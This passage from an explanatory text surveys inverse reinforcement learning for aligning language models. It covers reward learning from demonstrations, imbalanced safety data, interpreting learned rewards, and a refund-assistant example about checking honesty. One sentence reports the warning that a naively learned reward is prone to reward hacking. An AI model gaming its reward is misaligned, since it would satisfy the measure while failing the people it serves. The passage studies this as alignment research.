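Sun and van der Schaar tested their method on values, using data on helpful and harmless replies, and report strong results for both. They also warn that a reward learned naively from demonstrations is prone to reward hacking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* applies IRL to safety and notes that safety datasets contain too many common hazards and too few rare ones. A designer who collects street footage faces the same problem.

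It is also hard to find out which values a learned reward contains. Sun and van der Schaar's later survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), gives the potential transparency of language models as one reason to study them. Cai and colleagues' classifier writes out its reasoning, but they still found it hard to extract a short, stable list of what it rewards, and its preferences can change greatly during training.

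*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) makes the reward easier to interpret by basing it on only a few features of each reply. A small classifier learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. The method improved both untuned and already fine-tuned models, and a single model could learn to suit the preferences of different audiences.

For the refund assistant, the features might include whether the reply apologises, whether it gives a cause for the damage, and its length. The designer could then see if the learned reward favoured blaming the customer. She would still need the company's delivery records to check whether the stated cause was true. If such records exist, she can check that part of honesty against them and use the demonstrations to teach tact.
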